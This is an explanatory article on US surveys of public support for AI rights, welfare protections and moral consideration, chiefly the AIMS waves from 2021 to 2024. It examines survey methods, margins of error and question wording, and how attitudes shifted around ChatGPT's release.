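# Public support for AI rights, welfare protections and moral consideration

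## What surveys about AI rights and welfare measure

Surveys about AI rights and welfare measure what the public thinks humans owe AI systems, if anything. They cover whether it matters morally if an AI system suffers, whether the law should protect it from harm, and whether it should ever have rights. Academic researchers and polling firms have asked the public these questions since about 2020. A main source of repeated measurements is the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, a donor-funded research group, has run with American adults since 2021.

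Survey results on AI rights can look contradictory. In the 2023 wave of AIMS, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel happiness or suffering. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters by Noble Predictive Insights for The Center Square, 77% said AI should always be a tool that humans control, and 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, according to The Lion's *Poll* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

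The same people can give all of these answers. AIMS respondents were judging a being described in the question as able to suffer, while the voters were judging AI in general and had to choose between a tool and a holder of rights. Even within AIMS, about three-quarters of first-wave respondents with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, yet most respondents also agreed that robots and AIs should be subservient to humans (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*).

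Researchers have two reasons to study public opinion about AI with feelings, even though such AI may not exist. People may start to attribute feelings to AI systems long before anyone can establish whether the systems have them. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* that policymakers and developers will then have to act amid scientific uncertainty and public disagreement. Early surveys also give researchers a baseline for measuring later changes in attitudes.

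### Sentience, consciousness and subjective experience

Pollsters ask about different capacities. AIMS defines sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". Its definition of "robots/AIs" covers robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs, with or without a body, now or in the future, so one respondent may picture a humanoid robot and another a chatbot. Some AIMS statements omit the word "sentient". For instance, respondents judged whether the welfare of "robots/AIs" is among the world's most important social issues, without being told to assume that the machines feel anything. Pauketat and her co-authors left "welfare" and "moral circle" (the set of beings a person thinks deserve moral consideration) undefined, and they acknowledge that some respondents may have misunderstood the terms.

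Dreksler and colleagues asked instead about subjective experience, which they define as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", including both perceiving (such as sight or hearing) and feeling (such as pleasure or pain). They use the term to cover both consciousness, the capacity for any subjective experience, and sentience, the capacity for experience that feels good or bad. A machine that saw colours from its own point of view but never found anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient, and it is not obvious that anyone could wrong it by hurting it. So forecasts of AI with "subjective experience" and forecasts of "sentient" AI are not quite about the same thing. Dreksler and colleagues also warn that emphasising pleasure and pain may make respondents more sceptical.

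### Being owed something and being answerable for something

In philosophy and psychology, a moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and a moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible. Most adults are both. *Moral Typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) describes the two as matters of degree: people more often hold an adult than a child responsible for harm, and tend to see the child as more vulnerable to it.

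The idea rests on earlier work on mind perception, the mental capacities that people attribute to something. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) showed respondents photographs and short descriptions of characters, including an infant, an adult, a dead person and God, and asked them to judge the characters' minds. Using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which judgments rise and fall together, they found two dimensions, experience and agency. According to Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception*, experience includes hunger, fear, pain, rage, desire, pride, embarrassment and joy, while agency includes self-control, morality, memory, planning, communication, thought and recognizing emotions in others.

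Respondents rated ordinary adults high on both agency and experience and a dead person low on both, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). They rated God high on agency but low on experience. A fetus and a man in a persistent vegetative state scored low on agency and in the middle on experience, which Heather Gray took as a sign that people disagree about whether such beings feel. She and her co-authors tied agency to responsibility, and experience to rights and privileges. On this scheme, people who credit an AI with planning and reasoning but not with pain would rate it much as they rate God, holding it responsible for a good deal but granting it few rights.

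The AIMS score for mind perception combines experience and agency. Respondents rated current AIs from 0 to 100 on two measures of experience (experiencing emotions and having feelings) and two of agency (thinking analytically and being rational), and the researchers averaged the four ratings. If the ratings of analytic thinking and rationality each rose by ten points while the other two stayed the same, the score would rise by five points, even though respondents had become no more inclined to think that AI can suffer. Anyone interested in moral concern therefore needs the separate ratings.

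Survey questions also differ in whether they are about what AI should do or what people should do for it. A strong majority of the public told Dreksler and colleagues that AI systems with subjective experience should be held accountable for their actions, treat others well and behave honestly. These answers concern AI as a moral agent, so a respondent can agree with all three without caring what happens to the AI.

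### Concern, protection and rights

Survey questions about what people owe to AI differ in how much commitment they involve. The least demanding questions are about attitudes, which a respondent can hold without supporting any law. AIMS respondents rated how much moral concern they should show for eleven kinds of AI, from factory robots to exact digital copies of human brains, and said whether torturing a sentient AI is wrong.

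Welfare protections are rules that shield a being from harm without giving it rights of its own. AIMS includes statements supporting welfare standards, safeguards in scientific research and a ban on medical experiments on sentient AIs without their consent. Animal cruelty laws are a familiar model because they restrict how owners treat animals without giving the animals political representation or the power to sue.

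Rights go further than welfare protections. In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) distinguish legal personhood, the law's recognition of something as an entity with its own powers and capacities, from legal standing, the right to bring a claim or ask a court to enforce a duty. Companies have legal personhood even though they don't feel pain, so a person could favour it for AI for purely commercial reasons. Political rights, such as voting and citizenship, go further still. Dreksler and colleagues asked about these in a separate group of questions from protections, such as being respected or cared for like a pet, and found less support for political rights.

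Some polls combine these levels in a single answer. The Center Square's poll let voters call AI a tool, support "legal rights and personhood", or say "not sure", so a voter who wanted only a law against tormenting sentient machines had no suitable answer. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* (2025) reports a survey that offered a wider range of answers to people who had used AI for emotional or mental-health support. Of these, 34% said no AI should have legal rights whatever its abilities, 38% favoured "limited rights such as protections and obligations" for some very advanced AIs, 8% favoured eventual rights similar to those of humans, and 20% were unsure. The "limited rights" answer combines welfare protection with moral agency, so it is unclear whether the 38% wanted to protect AI, hold it accountable, or both.

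### How to read a survey figure

How far a survey's results generalise depends on how pollsters choose the sample. In a probability sample, they select respondents at random, and everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. In a quota sample, they recruit volunteers from online panels until the group matches the census on chosen traits. AIMS uses quotas for age, sex, region, race or ethnicity, education and income. Dreksler and colleagues recruited 825 American adults through the research platform Prolific, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Researchers call both probability and quota samples "nationally representative", but quotas ensure a match only on the chosen traits. In the 2024 Prolific sample reported in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), 0.7% of respondents had not finished high school,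 compared with 8.3% in the census estimates.

A change of survey platform can also affect measured trends. The Stony Brook researchers Jason Jones and Steven Skiena asked Americans in 2021 and 2023 whether a computer system able to do any intellectual task that a human can should have human rights. They moved to Prolific for the second round because Google had closed the survey service they used for the first, according to TBR News Media's *What does the American public really think of AI?* Jones described the new sample as doing "the same thing" as the old one. That seems generous, since Prolific draws on volunteers, and some of the difference between the rounds may come from the change of platform.

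After the interviews, pollsters usually weight the responses so that people from under-represented groups count for more and people from over-represented groups for less. This corrects the imbalance in the sample but makes the estimates less precise. The design effect measures this loss of precision, and dividing the number of interviews by it gives the effective sample size. The first AIMS wave had 1,232 respondents and a design effect of 1.308, so its estimates were about as precise as those from 942 equally weighted people.

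The margin of error follows from that number. For a share $p$ and an effective sample of $n$, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and it is widest when opinion splits evenly. The table applies the formula to four surveys. Two are general polls on AI that serve here only as examples of method: CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), with a sample of US adults, and AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), with a sample of likely voters that the AI Policy Institute polled online. The equal-weight margins are calculated from the number of interviews. For AIMS the weighted margin comes from the published effective sample; for the other three the effective sample is worked back from the published margin, on the assumption that it is a 95% margin.

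| Survey | Interviews | Margin with equal weights | Margin after weighting | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS 2021, Pauketat and colleagues | 1,232 | ±2.8 points | ±3.2 points | 942 |
| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 | ±2.2 points | ±2.5 points | about 1,540 |
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±3.1 points | ±4.2 points | about 540 |
| Verasight, September 2025 | 353 | ±5.2 points | ±6.8 points | about 210 |

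Verasight's 38% and 34% are too close to tell apart, given its margin of error of 6.8 points. Differences between subgroups can be just as uncertain. In the Center Square poll, 12% of independents favoured eventual rights for AI, against 11% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans, but the poll included only 297 independents, so the margin on their figure is nearly four points even before weighting. These margins cover only random sampling error. They do not account for differences between survey volunteers and everyone else, or for questions that steer people towards one answer, and those errors may well be larger on a subject as unfamiliar as this one.

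Most academic surveys in the field use agree–disagree scales. AIMS offers six options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", plus "no opinion". Its published agreement figures include people who "somewhat agree" and exclude those with no opinion from the total. In 2021, an average of 18% chose "no opinion" on the group of statements that includes legal rights. If the share was the same in 2023, the 38% who supported legal rights would be about 31% of all respondents. Excluding unsure respondents from the Center Square poll raises its 11% to 12.5%. Using the same base for both surveys narrows the gap between them a little, but most of it remains.

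Agree–disagree statements are also open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Pauketat and her co-authors say this may have affected AIMS, though they are somewhat reassured that respondents also agreed that AI is threatening and should be subservient. Those answers count against the idea that people were only trying to sound kind, but they are weaker evidence against acquiescence, because a tendency to agree could have produced them too.

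Many published results are indices, single scores that average several questions. An index is more stable than any one answer but harder to interpret. The AIMS index called "Pro-AS Activism" (AS stands for artificial sentience) averages nine statements that range from support for research safeguards to willingness to join a demonstration. A higher score means a more sympathetic outlook, but it does not necessarily mean that more people want legal rights for AI. The researchers exclude "no opinion" answers from percentages but score them as 4 in an index, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7, so a large undecided group pulls the average towards the middle.

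### The two events of 2022

Two events occurred between the early and later rounds of the American trend surveys. In June 2022 the press reported Google engineer Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. Some commentators dismissed the claim as premature, and others called it a distraction from more pressing risks. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let millions of people try a conversational AI system for themselves.

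The first AIMS wave ran in November and December 2021. The second, which Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) describe in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, ran in April and May 2023, and the third in late 2024. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that the Sentience Institute ran another in 2025. The first two AIMS waves and Jones and Skiena's rounds, in March 2021 and April 2023, fell before and after both the LaMDA story and the release of ChatGPT. Neither team collected data between those events, from June to November 2022, so their data cannot separate the effect of one from the other, or of either from the general increase in AI news that followed.

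## US opinion before and after ChatGPT

The AIMS survey is probably the most detailed record of how US opinion on sentient AI changed around the release of ChatGPT, because Americans answered the same questions a year before the release and again about five months after it. Opinion changed less than the researchers' own summaries suggest. Between 2021 and 2023 Americans came to see AI as more threatening and better at thinking, and their moral concern for some specific kinds of AI rose, but their views on whether sentient AI deserves respect, protection or legal rights hardly changed.

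### How AIMS works

Pauketat and colleagues designed the survey in 2021. For each wave, the polling company Ipsos recruits a fresh sample from its own iSay panel and others such as Dynata and Disqo. The abstract of *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), an academic paper on the 2021 and 2023 data, describes AIMS as "longitudinal", which often means that a study returns to the same people. Because AIMS uses fresh samples, it can track the public's average but cannot identify who changed their mind.

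The table covers the three main waves with published trend data.

| Wave | Fieldwork | Interviews | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 1.308 | 942 |
| 2023 | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 1.05 | 1,109 |
| 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 1.07 | 1,023 |

A supplement run between May and July 2023 also had, by coincidence, 1,099 respondents. It covered catastrophic risks from AI, safety, regulation, beliefs about AI sentience and attitudes to specific systems (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). It had no counterpart in 2021, so its results can't be used to measure change since then.

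The 2021 sample needed much heavier weighting than the later ones. Recruiters could not fill some categories, including income and education, so the team extended recruitment, according to Pauketat (2022), in *Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. The researchers then weighted the sample by raking, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches the census on one trait, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until all the traits match. Raking cannot fix differences between, say, low-income people who join survey panels and low-income people who don't. If those differences were larger in 2021 than in later waves, they would look like a change in opinion.

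Respondents first answered two blocks of questions in random order, one on the moral consideration of AI and the other on its place in society, including whether it is a threat. They then made forecasts about sentient AI, and after that answered questions about animals and the environment, psychological tendencies and demographics. The questionnaire used the definitions and agreement scale quoted earlier. Between 2021 and 2023, the researchers changed only the codes that respondents typed to say that sentient AI already exists or never will.

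Pauketat and colleagues also chose flat statements, such as "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect", over hypotheticals that begin with "if", because the meaning of a hypothetical could drift as society and technology changed, which would spoil comparisons over time. The drawback is that the wording implies that sentient AI is possible. Someone who finds the idea absurd has to choose "no opinion" or respond to a statement whose premise they reject, and that problem is the same in every wave.

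### Predictions and results in 2021

In October 2021, before fieldwork began, the Sentience Institute's researchers publicly registered their predictions for the survey. For each question they gave an 80% credible interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. According to Pauketat, 53 of the 77 results fell inside these ranges, compared with about 62 expected if the researchers had judged their uncertainty correctly. Of the other 24 results, 18 were above the range and six were below it.

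These 77 questions covered forecasts and perceptions of threat as well as moral attitudes. The team concluded that there was more moral consideration of sentient AI than it had expected, but the evidence is a little weaker than this suggests. Four people made predictions, but two of them had taken "agreement" to exclude respondents who only "somewhat agree", so the comparison in the team's full report uses only the other two people's predictions.

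Pauketat also describes a test in which users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the results of five survey questions. They made their forecasts over two weeks in March 2022, after the interviews but before the institute published the data, and between 30 and 47 people forecast each question. The AIMS figures are shares of respondents with an opinion, except in the first row, where they are shares of all respondents.

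| Answer in AIMS 2021 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI could be possible ("yes") | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| Support a global ban on developing AI sentience | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| Support legal rights for sentient AI | 14.8% | 37.2% |
| AI welfare is one of the world's most important social issues | 3.7% | 30.3% |
| AI may harm future generations | 65.7% | 69.2% |

The forecasters came close on whether sentient AI is possible and whether AI may harm future generations. Their forecasts were far too low on the other three questions, especially the one on AI welfare. In 2021, three in ten Americans with a view agreed that the welfare of robots is among the world's most important issues, but some of them probably agreed with a sympathetic-sounding statement without weighing it against war or poverty. The forecasters may therefore have misjudged how readily people agree with survey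 statements, as well as how much they care about AI.

The Sentience Institute's team has often described concern for AI as "surprisingly high". That description is relative to what forecasters expected in 2021, so it doesn't show whether opinion has changed.

### What changed from 2021 to 2023

In their 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 measures across the two waves, counting individual questions and the indices that combine them. The usual statistical test has a one-in-twenty risk of a false positive, so about five of the 93 would appear to change even if public opinion had stayed the same.

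The researchers dealt with this by applying a false discovery rate correction, which limits the share of false alarms among the results that pass. The standard version starts from each result's p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if nothing had really changed. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a threshold that depends on the rank. For nine results out of 93 to pass, the ninth-smallest p-value can be no larger than

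$$\frac{9}{93}\times 0.05\approx 0.0048$$

which is about one in 200, compared with one in twenty for a single test.

Nine measures did pass, including increases in perceived threat, mind perception, moral concern for animal-like companion robots, exposure to stories and information about AI, and the estimated likelihood of sentient AI within 100 years. Some of the nine may overlap because an index and its questions count as separate comparisons. The researchers described public opinion in 2023 as "largely consistent" with 2021.

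None of the general statements about how to treat sentient AI changed significantly. Support for granting it legal rights went from 37.2% to 37.7%, which is well within the range of chance. Each wave has its own sampling error, and the error on the difference combines the two. With about 1,200 people in each wave and support near 37%, the 95% margin on a change is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.37\times 0.63\left(\frac{1}{1200}+\frac{1}{1200}\right)}\approx 0.039$$

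or about four percentage points. The true margin is a little wider. Weighting reduces the effective samples to 942 and 1,109, and the percentages leave out people with no opinion, who made up 14.5% of respondents on this question in 2021. If the same share had no opinion in 2023, the margin grows to about 4.5 points. Support for legal rights may therefore have fallen by as much as four points or risen by as much as five. AIMS makes a surge in support after ChatGPT very unlikely, but a modest shift in either direction could have escaped it.

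Some of the general measures fell. Agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect went from 74.9% to 71%. That drop of about four points is within the margin of roughly 4.2 points from the same calculation, so chance could account for it. Pauketat and her co-authors also found a non-significant fall in support for welfare standards, which was 59.0% in 2021.

### Did moral concern rise?

The researchers have summarised these results in stronger terms elsewhere. A Sentience Institute post on the Effective Altruism Forum reported "significant increases from 2021 to 2023 in moral concern", along with increases in mind perception, perceived threat and support for bans on sentience-related technology. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* also presents a rise in moral concern as its main finding.

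The increase comes from ratings of concern for eleven types of AI. In 2021, average concern was 3.33 for exact digital copies of human brains and 2.46 for AI video game characters. The academic paper reports that concern rose significantly for all the types except video game characters. The 2023 report highlights only the increase for animal-like companion robots and treats the increases for other types, such as complex language algorithms, as raw changes that may or may not last.

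Both accounts draw on the same main waves, so the difference probably lies in the statistical tests. Suppose that concern for retail robots rose with a p-value of 0.02. Among 93 comparisons, nine of which pass, that increase fails. Among eleven comparisons, ten of which have similarly small p-values, the threshold for the tenth is

$$\frac{10}{11}\times 0.05\approx 0.045$$

and the same increase passes. Whether or not this accounts for the whole discrepancy, the increases were small enough for their significance to depend on the method.

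Concern for particular kinds of AI probably rose a little, but "rising moral concern" wrongly suggests that Americans became more willing to protect sentient AI. Their answers to the statements that test this directly were flat or slightly down. The difference may come from the wording, because respondents to the questions about named types were not told to assume that a personal assistant or a cleaning robot can feel anything. They were rating products that had become more familiar since 2021, and people can feel a little warmer towards familiar products without changing their view of what a suffering machine would be owed.

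Pauketat and colleagues offer a more worrying interpretation. They suggest that growing fear of AI may erode support for protecting it, and they compare the likely outcome to the treatment of farmed animals, whose feelings people acknowledge without giving them adequate protection. The evidence for this is weak. The drop in support for protections was not statistically significant, and because each survey wave had different respondents, nobody can check whether those who became more afraid also became less sympathetic. In the 2021 data, caution about developing sentient AI was mostly unrelated to moral consideration, though more cautious respondents tended to expect AI welfare to be less important in the future and to need less advocacy.

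### Threat and mind perception

The increase in perceived threat is easier to interpret because it appeared in both the report and the paper and doesn't depend on a particular reading of the questions. Perceived threat was already high in 2021, when 64.5% of people with an opinion thought that AI might harm people in the United States and 69.2% thought that it might harm future generations, according to Pauketat and colleagues.

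Mind perception is harder to interpret. In 2021, respondents rated current AIs at 62.7 out of 100 for thinking analytically and 51.4 for being rational, but only 34.3 for experiencing emotions and 33.7 for having feelings. The researchers say the 2023 increase was mainly in analytic thinking. That is an increase in perceived agency, and it is weak evidence about whether people think AI can suffer.

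The increase may not reflect a change of attitude. The question is about "current" robots and AIs, and the AI people could see in spring 2023 was different from the AI of late 2021. Someone who applied the same standard in both years, but had watched a chatbot draft a legal letter or debug a program in between, would have had good reason to give a higher score the second time.

### Belief that some AI is already sentient

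The share of AIMS respondents who said that sentient AI already exists did not clearly change after ChatGPT's release. Asked whether any robots or AIs that currently exist are sentient, 18.1% said yes in 2021, 18.8% in the 2023 main wave and 17% in late 2024, when another 45% said no and 38% were not sure. The 17% figure is unweighted, but the differences are all smaller than the margin of error for a change between waves, which is more than three points.

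The Sentience Institute reports that 20% of Americans believed in 2023 that some AI was sentient. Rounding does not explain the difference from 18.8%, and the 20% figure probably comes from the supplement. The institute also reports that 10% of Americans thought ChatGPT was sentient. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least half of those who believed some AI was sentient did not think ChatGPT was.

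Nearly one in five Americans already held this belief a year before ChatGPT existed, so it does not depend on experience with modern chatbots. The share stayed roughly the same through three years of rapid improvement in AI. The survey did not ask which machines respondents had in mind. Some may have been thinking of laboratory systems or robots from the news, while others may have guessed or taken "sentient" to mean something like "responsive" despite the definition.

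### The 2024 wave

In a February 2026 report, Pauketat and colleagues chart the AIMS indices from 2021 to 2024 and advise that trends "should be interpreted with caution." The report mainly compares the Ipsos respondents with a separate sample from Prolific and contains little discussion of the trends. The Sentience Institute's 2025 wave came too late to be included in the chart.

On a rough comparison of published averages, the increase in mind perception found in 2023 had disappeared by the end of 2024. The four ratings averaged 45.5 out of 100 in 2021 and 45.6 in 2024. Only the 2021 figure is weighted, but the 2024 sample needed little weighting, so the adjustment would probably move its average only slightly.

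This is surprising because AI systems were much more capable by late 2024 and far more people had heard of them. ChatGPT's novelty may have inflated the ratings in spring 2023, when it had been public for only a few months. People may also have raised their standards for what counts as thinking as they got used to chatbots. Or the 2023 sample may have included more people impressed by AI. Three waves are too few to choose between these explanations, but they are some evidence against the idea that ChatGPT permanently changed how much mind Americans see in machines.

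The other 2024 indices suggest more unease than sympathy. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, respondents averaged 4.72 on perceived threat and 4.82 on caution towards the development of sentient AI, but 3.98 on how people should treat sentient AI and 3.81 on supporting or campaigning for its protection. The near-neutral average on treatment is compatible with majority support for respecting sentient AI, because that index also includes the much less popular claim that AI welfare is among the world's most important issues. The steadiest change across the three waves was in support for a ban on developing sentient AI, which rose from 58% to 62% to 66%.

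### Why the comparison cannot credit ChatGPT

The 2023 report opens by presenting the new data as a test of opinion "from before to after the popularization of ChatGPT". The comparison can show that opinion differed between the two dates, but not that ChatGPT caused the difference. That would require an estimate of what opinion would have been in 2023 without ChatGPT. AIMS has no comparison group that could provide one, because every American adult lived through the same two years.

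The survey also has no waves before 2021, and several earlier ones could have revealed whether perceived threat was already rising. If it had been climbing steadily since 2015, as AI appeared more often in films and news stories, the 2021 and 2023 results could look the same even if ChatGPT had no effect.

ChatGPT was also only one of several developments in AI between the two waves. The LaMDA story broke in June 2022, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion were released to the public that year. By the second wave, the media were also giving a lot of attention to warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Any of these could have made people more fearful, and the extinction warnings seem at least as likely a cause as ChatGPT.

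Direct experience of ChatGPT may not have been common enough to shift national averages by itself. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, two years after ChatGPT's release, only 29% of respondents said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48% reported none of the experiences listed, which also included talking about AI with friends or family. These figures probably miss some users, because people who type questions into ChatGPT may not think of that as a conversation with a robot. Even so, many people who changed their view of AI must have done so through news coverage and other people's accounts.

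The 2021 data fit that explanation. Pauketat and colleagues found that owning an AI or robotic device did not predict moral consideration of AI, while exposure to stories and information about AI predicted five of the six moral consideration indices. But the direction of that link is also uncertain, because people who already care about AI or find it interesting are more likely to read about it and watch films about it. The researchers acknowledge in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* that their design supports few conclusions about causes. Stronger evidence would have to come from interviewing the same people repeatedly and recording when each began using chatbots, or from experiments that randomly vary what people read or hear about AI.

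## Which protections and rights people support

Americans' views on sentient AI vary far more by question than by year. In the 2023 AIMS data, agreement ranged from about 36% to about 76%, depending on the statement. Most people with a view condemn cruelty to sentient AI, a smaller majority support welfare rules, and well under half support anything called a right.

### How support falls in AIMS

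*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the academic paper discussed above, gives the 2023 figures for each statement. Two different samples responded to ten of the statements, which referred to sentient AIs in the main wave and to AIs in general in the supplement. The table shortens the statements and orders them by support. As before, the percentages leave out people with no opinion.

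| Statement | Sentient AIs | AIs in general |
|---|---|---|
| Torturing them is wrong | 76.4% | 60.7% |
| They deserve respect | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| Research practices should include safeguards for their wellbeing | 65.2% | not asked |
| Physically damaging them without their consent is wrong | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Welfare standards should protect them | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| I support campaigns against their exploitation | 55.8% | 53.0% |
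| Governments and companies should fund research that protects them | 52.0% | 41.8% |
| A global ban on medical experiments on them without consent | 49.2% | not asked |
| A global ban on using them for labour without consent | 47.9% | not asked |
| Reprogramming them without consent is wrong | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| They belong in the moral circle | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| A "bill of rights" to protect their wellbeing | 39.4% | not asked |
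| Legal rights | 37.7% | 26.8% |
| I would consider joining a demonstration against their mistreatment | 35.6% | 29.3% |

The 76.4% for torture is the figure for AIs in general plus the published 15.7-point difference. Each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. The public is about evenly split on banning medical experiments and on banning labour without consent, and these data don't show which ban is more popular.

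Respondents give up almost nothing by agreeing with the statements at the top. Few people want to torture a machine, and respect can mean no more than good manners. The proposals further down start to restrict what people build AI to do. A ban on labour without consent would rule out most reasons for making a sentient AI, so 47.9% support is arguably high. Some of those supporters may have reacted to the phrase "without their consent", which makes nearly any practice sound objectionable.

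But that phrase can't explain the whole pattern, because it appears in two statements that got different answers. About 65% thought it wrong to physically damage a sentient AI without its consent, while 45% thought it wrong to reprogram one without its consent. Reprogramming could be much worse for the AI, since it could change what the system wants or remembers. Respondents may have pictured physical damage as an injury and reprogramming as maintenance. They may also have wanted to keep the ability to correct a machine that misbehaves, which a ban on reprogramming without consent would remove.

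The word "rights" also seems to lower support by itself. Welfare standards and the "bill of rights" had the same stated purpose of protecting the wellbeing of sentient AIs, but support was 57.5% for the standards and 39.4% for the bill. The comparison is imperfect because the bill of rights appeared only in the supplement, whose other questions dealt more with risks to humans. However, support for legal rights was 37.7% in the same sample as welfare standards, so that gap of nearly 20 points does not come from a difference in samples.

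In the main wave, 56.0% supported a global ban on applications that put the welfare of "robots/AIs" at risk, with no mention of sentience, whereas only 42.9% of the supplement sample supported welfare standards for AIs in general. The 56.0% is a poor measure of sympathy for AIs, because a ban on AI applications can also appeal to people who worry about the dangers of AI.

The supplement also included three statements about what people should do "if a large language model develops the capacity to suffer". A large language model is the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Anthis and colleagues found that 67.9% agreed that "we must ensure we don't cause unnecessary suffering", 56.9% agreed that we must pay more attention to the models' welfare, and 50.4% agreed that we must respect their personhood.

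The first of these is close to the weakest demand anyone could make for a being that suffers, since it rules out only suffering that serves no purpose. About a third of respondents still did not agree, though some of them may have rejected the premise that the model could suffer. The 50.4% support for personhood looks surprisingly high beside the 39.4% for the bill of rights in the same survey. But the researchers did not define personhood, and someone can respect a being's personhood in the everyday sense without wanting a court to recognise it as a legal person.

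### Eleven rights, one at a time

When a survey asks only about "legal rights", respondents must decide for themselves which rights that means. Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked about eleven rights separately in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*. They started from a 2017 draft report of the European Parliament, which suggested that the law could give advanced robots "electronic personalities". After experts objected, the final report proposed "a specific legal status" instead.

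The team chose rights that scholars had proposed, that some non-human entity already held, or that were directly relevant to AI. Some would serve a practical purpose. If an AI could hold assets, for instance, a court could punish it by confiscating them, as courts do with companies. Others came from recent events, such as the right to a nationality, which the team included because Saudi Arabia had given honorary citizenship to a robot called Sophia in 2017.

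Researchers recruited 1,270 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Each respondent rated eleven statements, one per right, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then read one of four short texts about who can hold rights and rated eleven statements again. The researchers randomly varied whether the statements concerned robots or AI programs and whether they described these as "fully autonomous". They also varied the phrasing of each statement.

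The results are averages on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so a score of −1 corresponds to "somewhat disagree".

| Right | Before the text | Change | After the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against cruel punishment and treatment | 0.17 | +0.04 | 0.21 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | +0.21 | −0.18 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | +0.14 | −0.25 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | +0.17 | −0.41 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | +0.20 | −0.54 |
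| Pay for work | −0.80 | +0.29 | −0.51 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | +0.29 | −0.51 |
| To sue and be sued | −0.83 | +0.28 | −0.55 |
| To enter contracts | −0.86 | +0.29 | −0.57 |
| Life | −0.96 | +0.30 | −0.67 |
| To hold assets | −0.98 | +0.32 | −0.66 |

The paper prints the first contracts figure without its minus sign, but the accompanying text and the later score show that respondents were opposed.

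Respondents rejected every right except protection from cruelty, which averaged barely above neutral. Support was much stronger in the AIMS survey, where 60.7% said that torturing AIs in general is wrong. Different samples and dates may explain some of the gap, but the wording of the statements probably matters more.

Lima and colleagues used three styles of phrasing. An indirect statement describes what people may do to the AI, a direct one makes the AI the subject of the sentence, and an explicit one uses the word "right", as in "Robots should have the right against cruel punishment or treatment". The explicit version of this statement did much worse than the other two. The researchers measured the gap with Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers, $s$:

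$$g\approx\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}$$

For the cruelty statement the explicit version trailed by at least 0.389. The published change of 0.038 points corresponds to a $g$ of 0.028, which implies a spread of about 1.36, so the gap was at least $0.389\times1.36\approx0.53$ points. If each style reached about a third of respondents, and the average across all three was 0.17, the explicit version must have averaged roughly

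$$0.17-\tfrac{2}{3}\times0.53\approx-0.18$$

or lower. On this rough estimate, the one right that the public is supposed to favour falls slightly below neutral as soon as the statement calls it a right. The researchers reach a similar conclusion in words: people think cruelty to AI and robots unacceptable, but don't see a right as a reasonable way to prevent it.

Indirect phrasing increased support for several other rights, including contracts, where "Valid contracts can have robots as parties" drew far more support than the explicit version. But it lowered support for the right to life, where "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots" drew less support than a more abstract statement that gave robots this right. Respondents seem to have supported the right to life less when the wording made clear that people could not turn robots off.

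### What the corrective texts changed

Each of the four texts was a set of six to nine illustrated cards, and respondents took about a minute and a half on average to read them. The researchers wrote them to correct what they saw as common misconceptions about legal personhood:

- The "non-human" text gave examples of non-human entities with legal rights, such as companies and New Zealand's Whanganui River.
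- The "descriptive" text explained directly that legal personhood does not belong only to humans and other natural beings.
- The "normative" text explained that scholars disagree about what an entity needs in order to qualify.
- The "human" text described people with limited rights, including slaves and women in the past and children today.

Scores rose after each of the four texts. The non-human text had the largest overall effect ($g$ = 0.44), followed by the descriptive (0.28), normative (0.14) and human (0.13) texts. After respondents read the non-human text, scores rose by 0.60 points on the right to sue and be sued and by 0.58 on contracts. Companies have these rights, and the cards had included this fact. About 17% of respondents who began with a negative average ended with a positive one, but the average response did not change from disagreement to agreement for any right.

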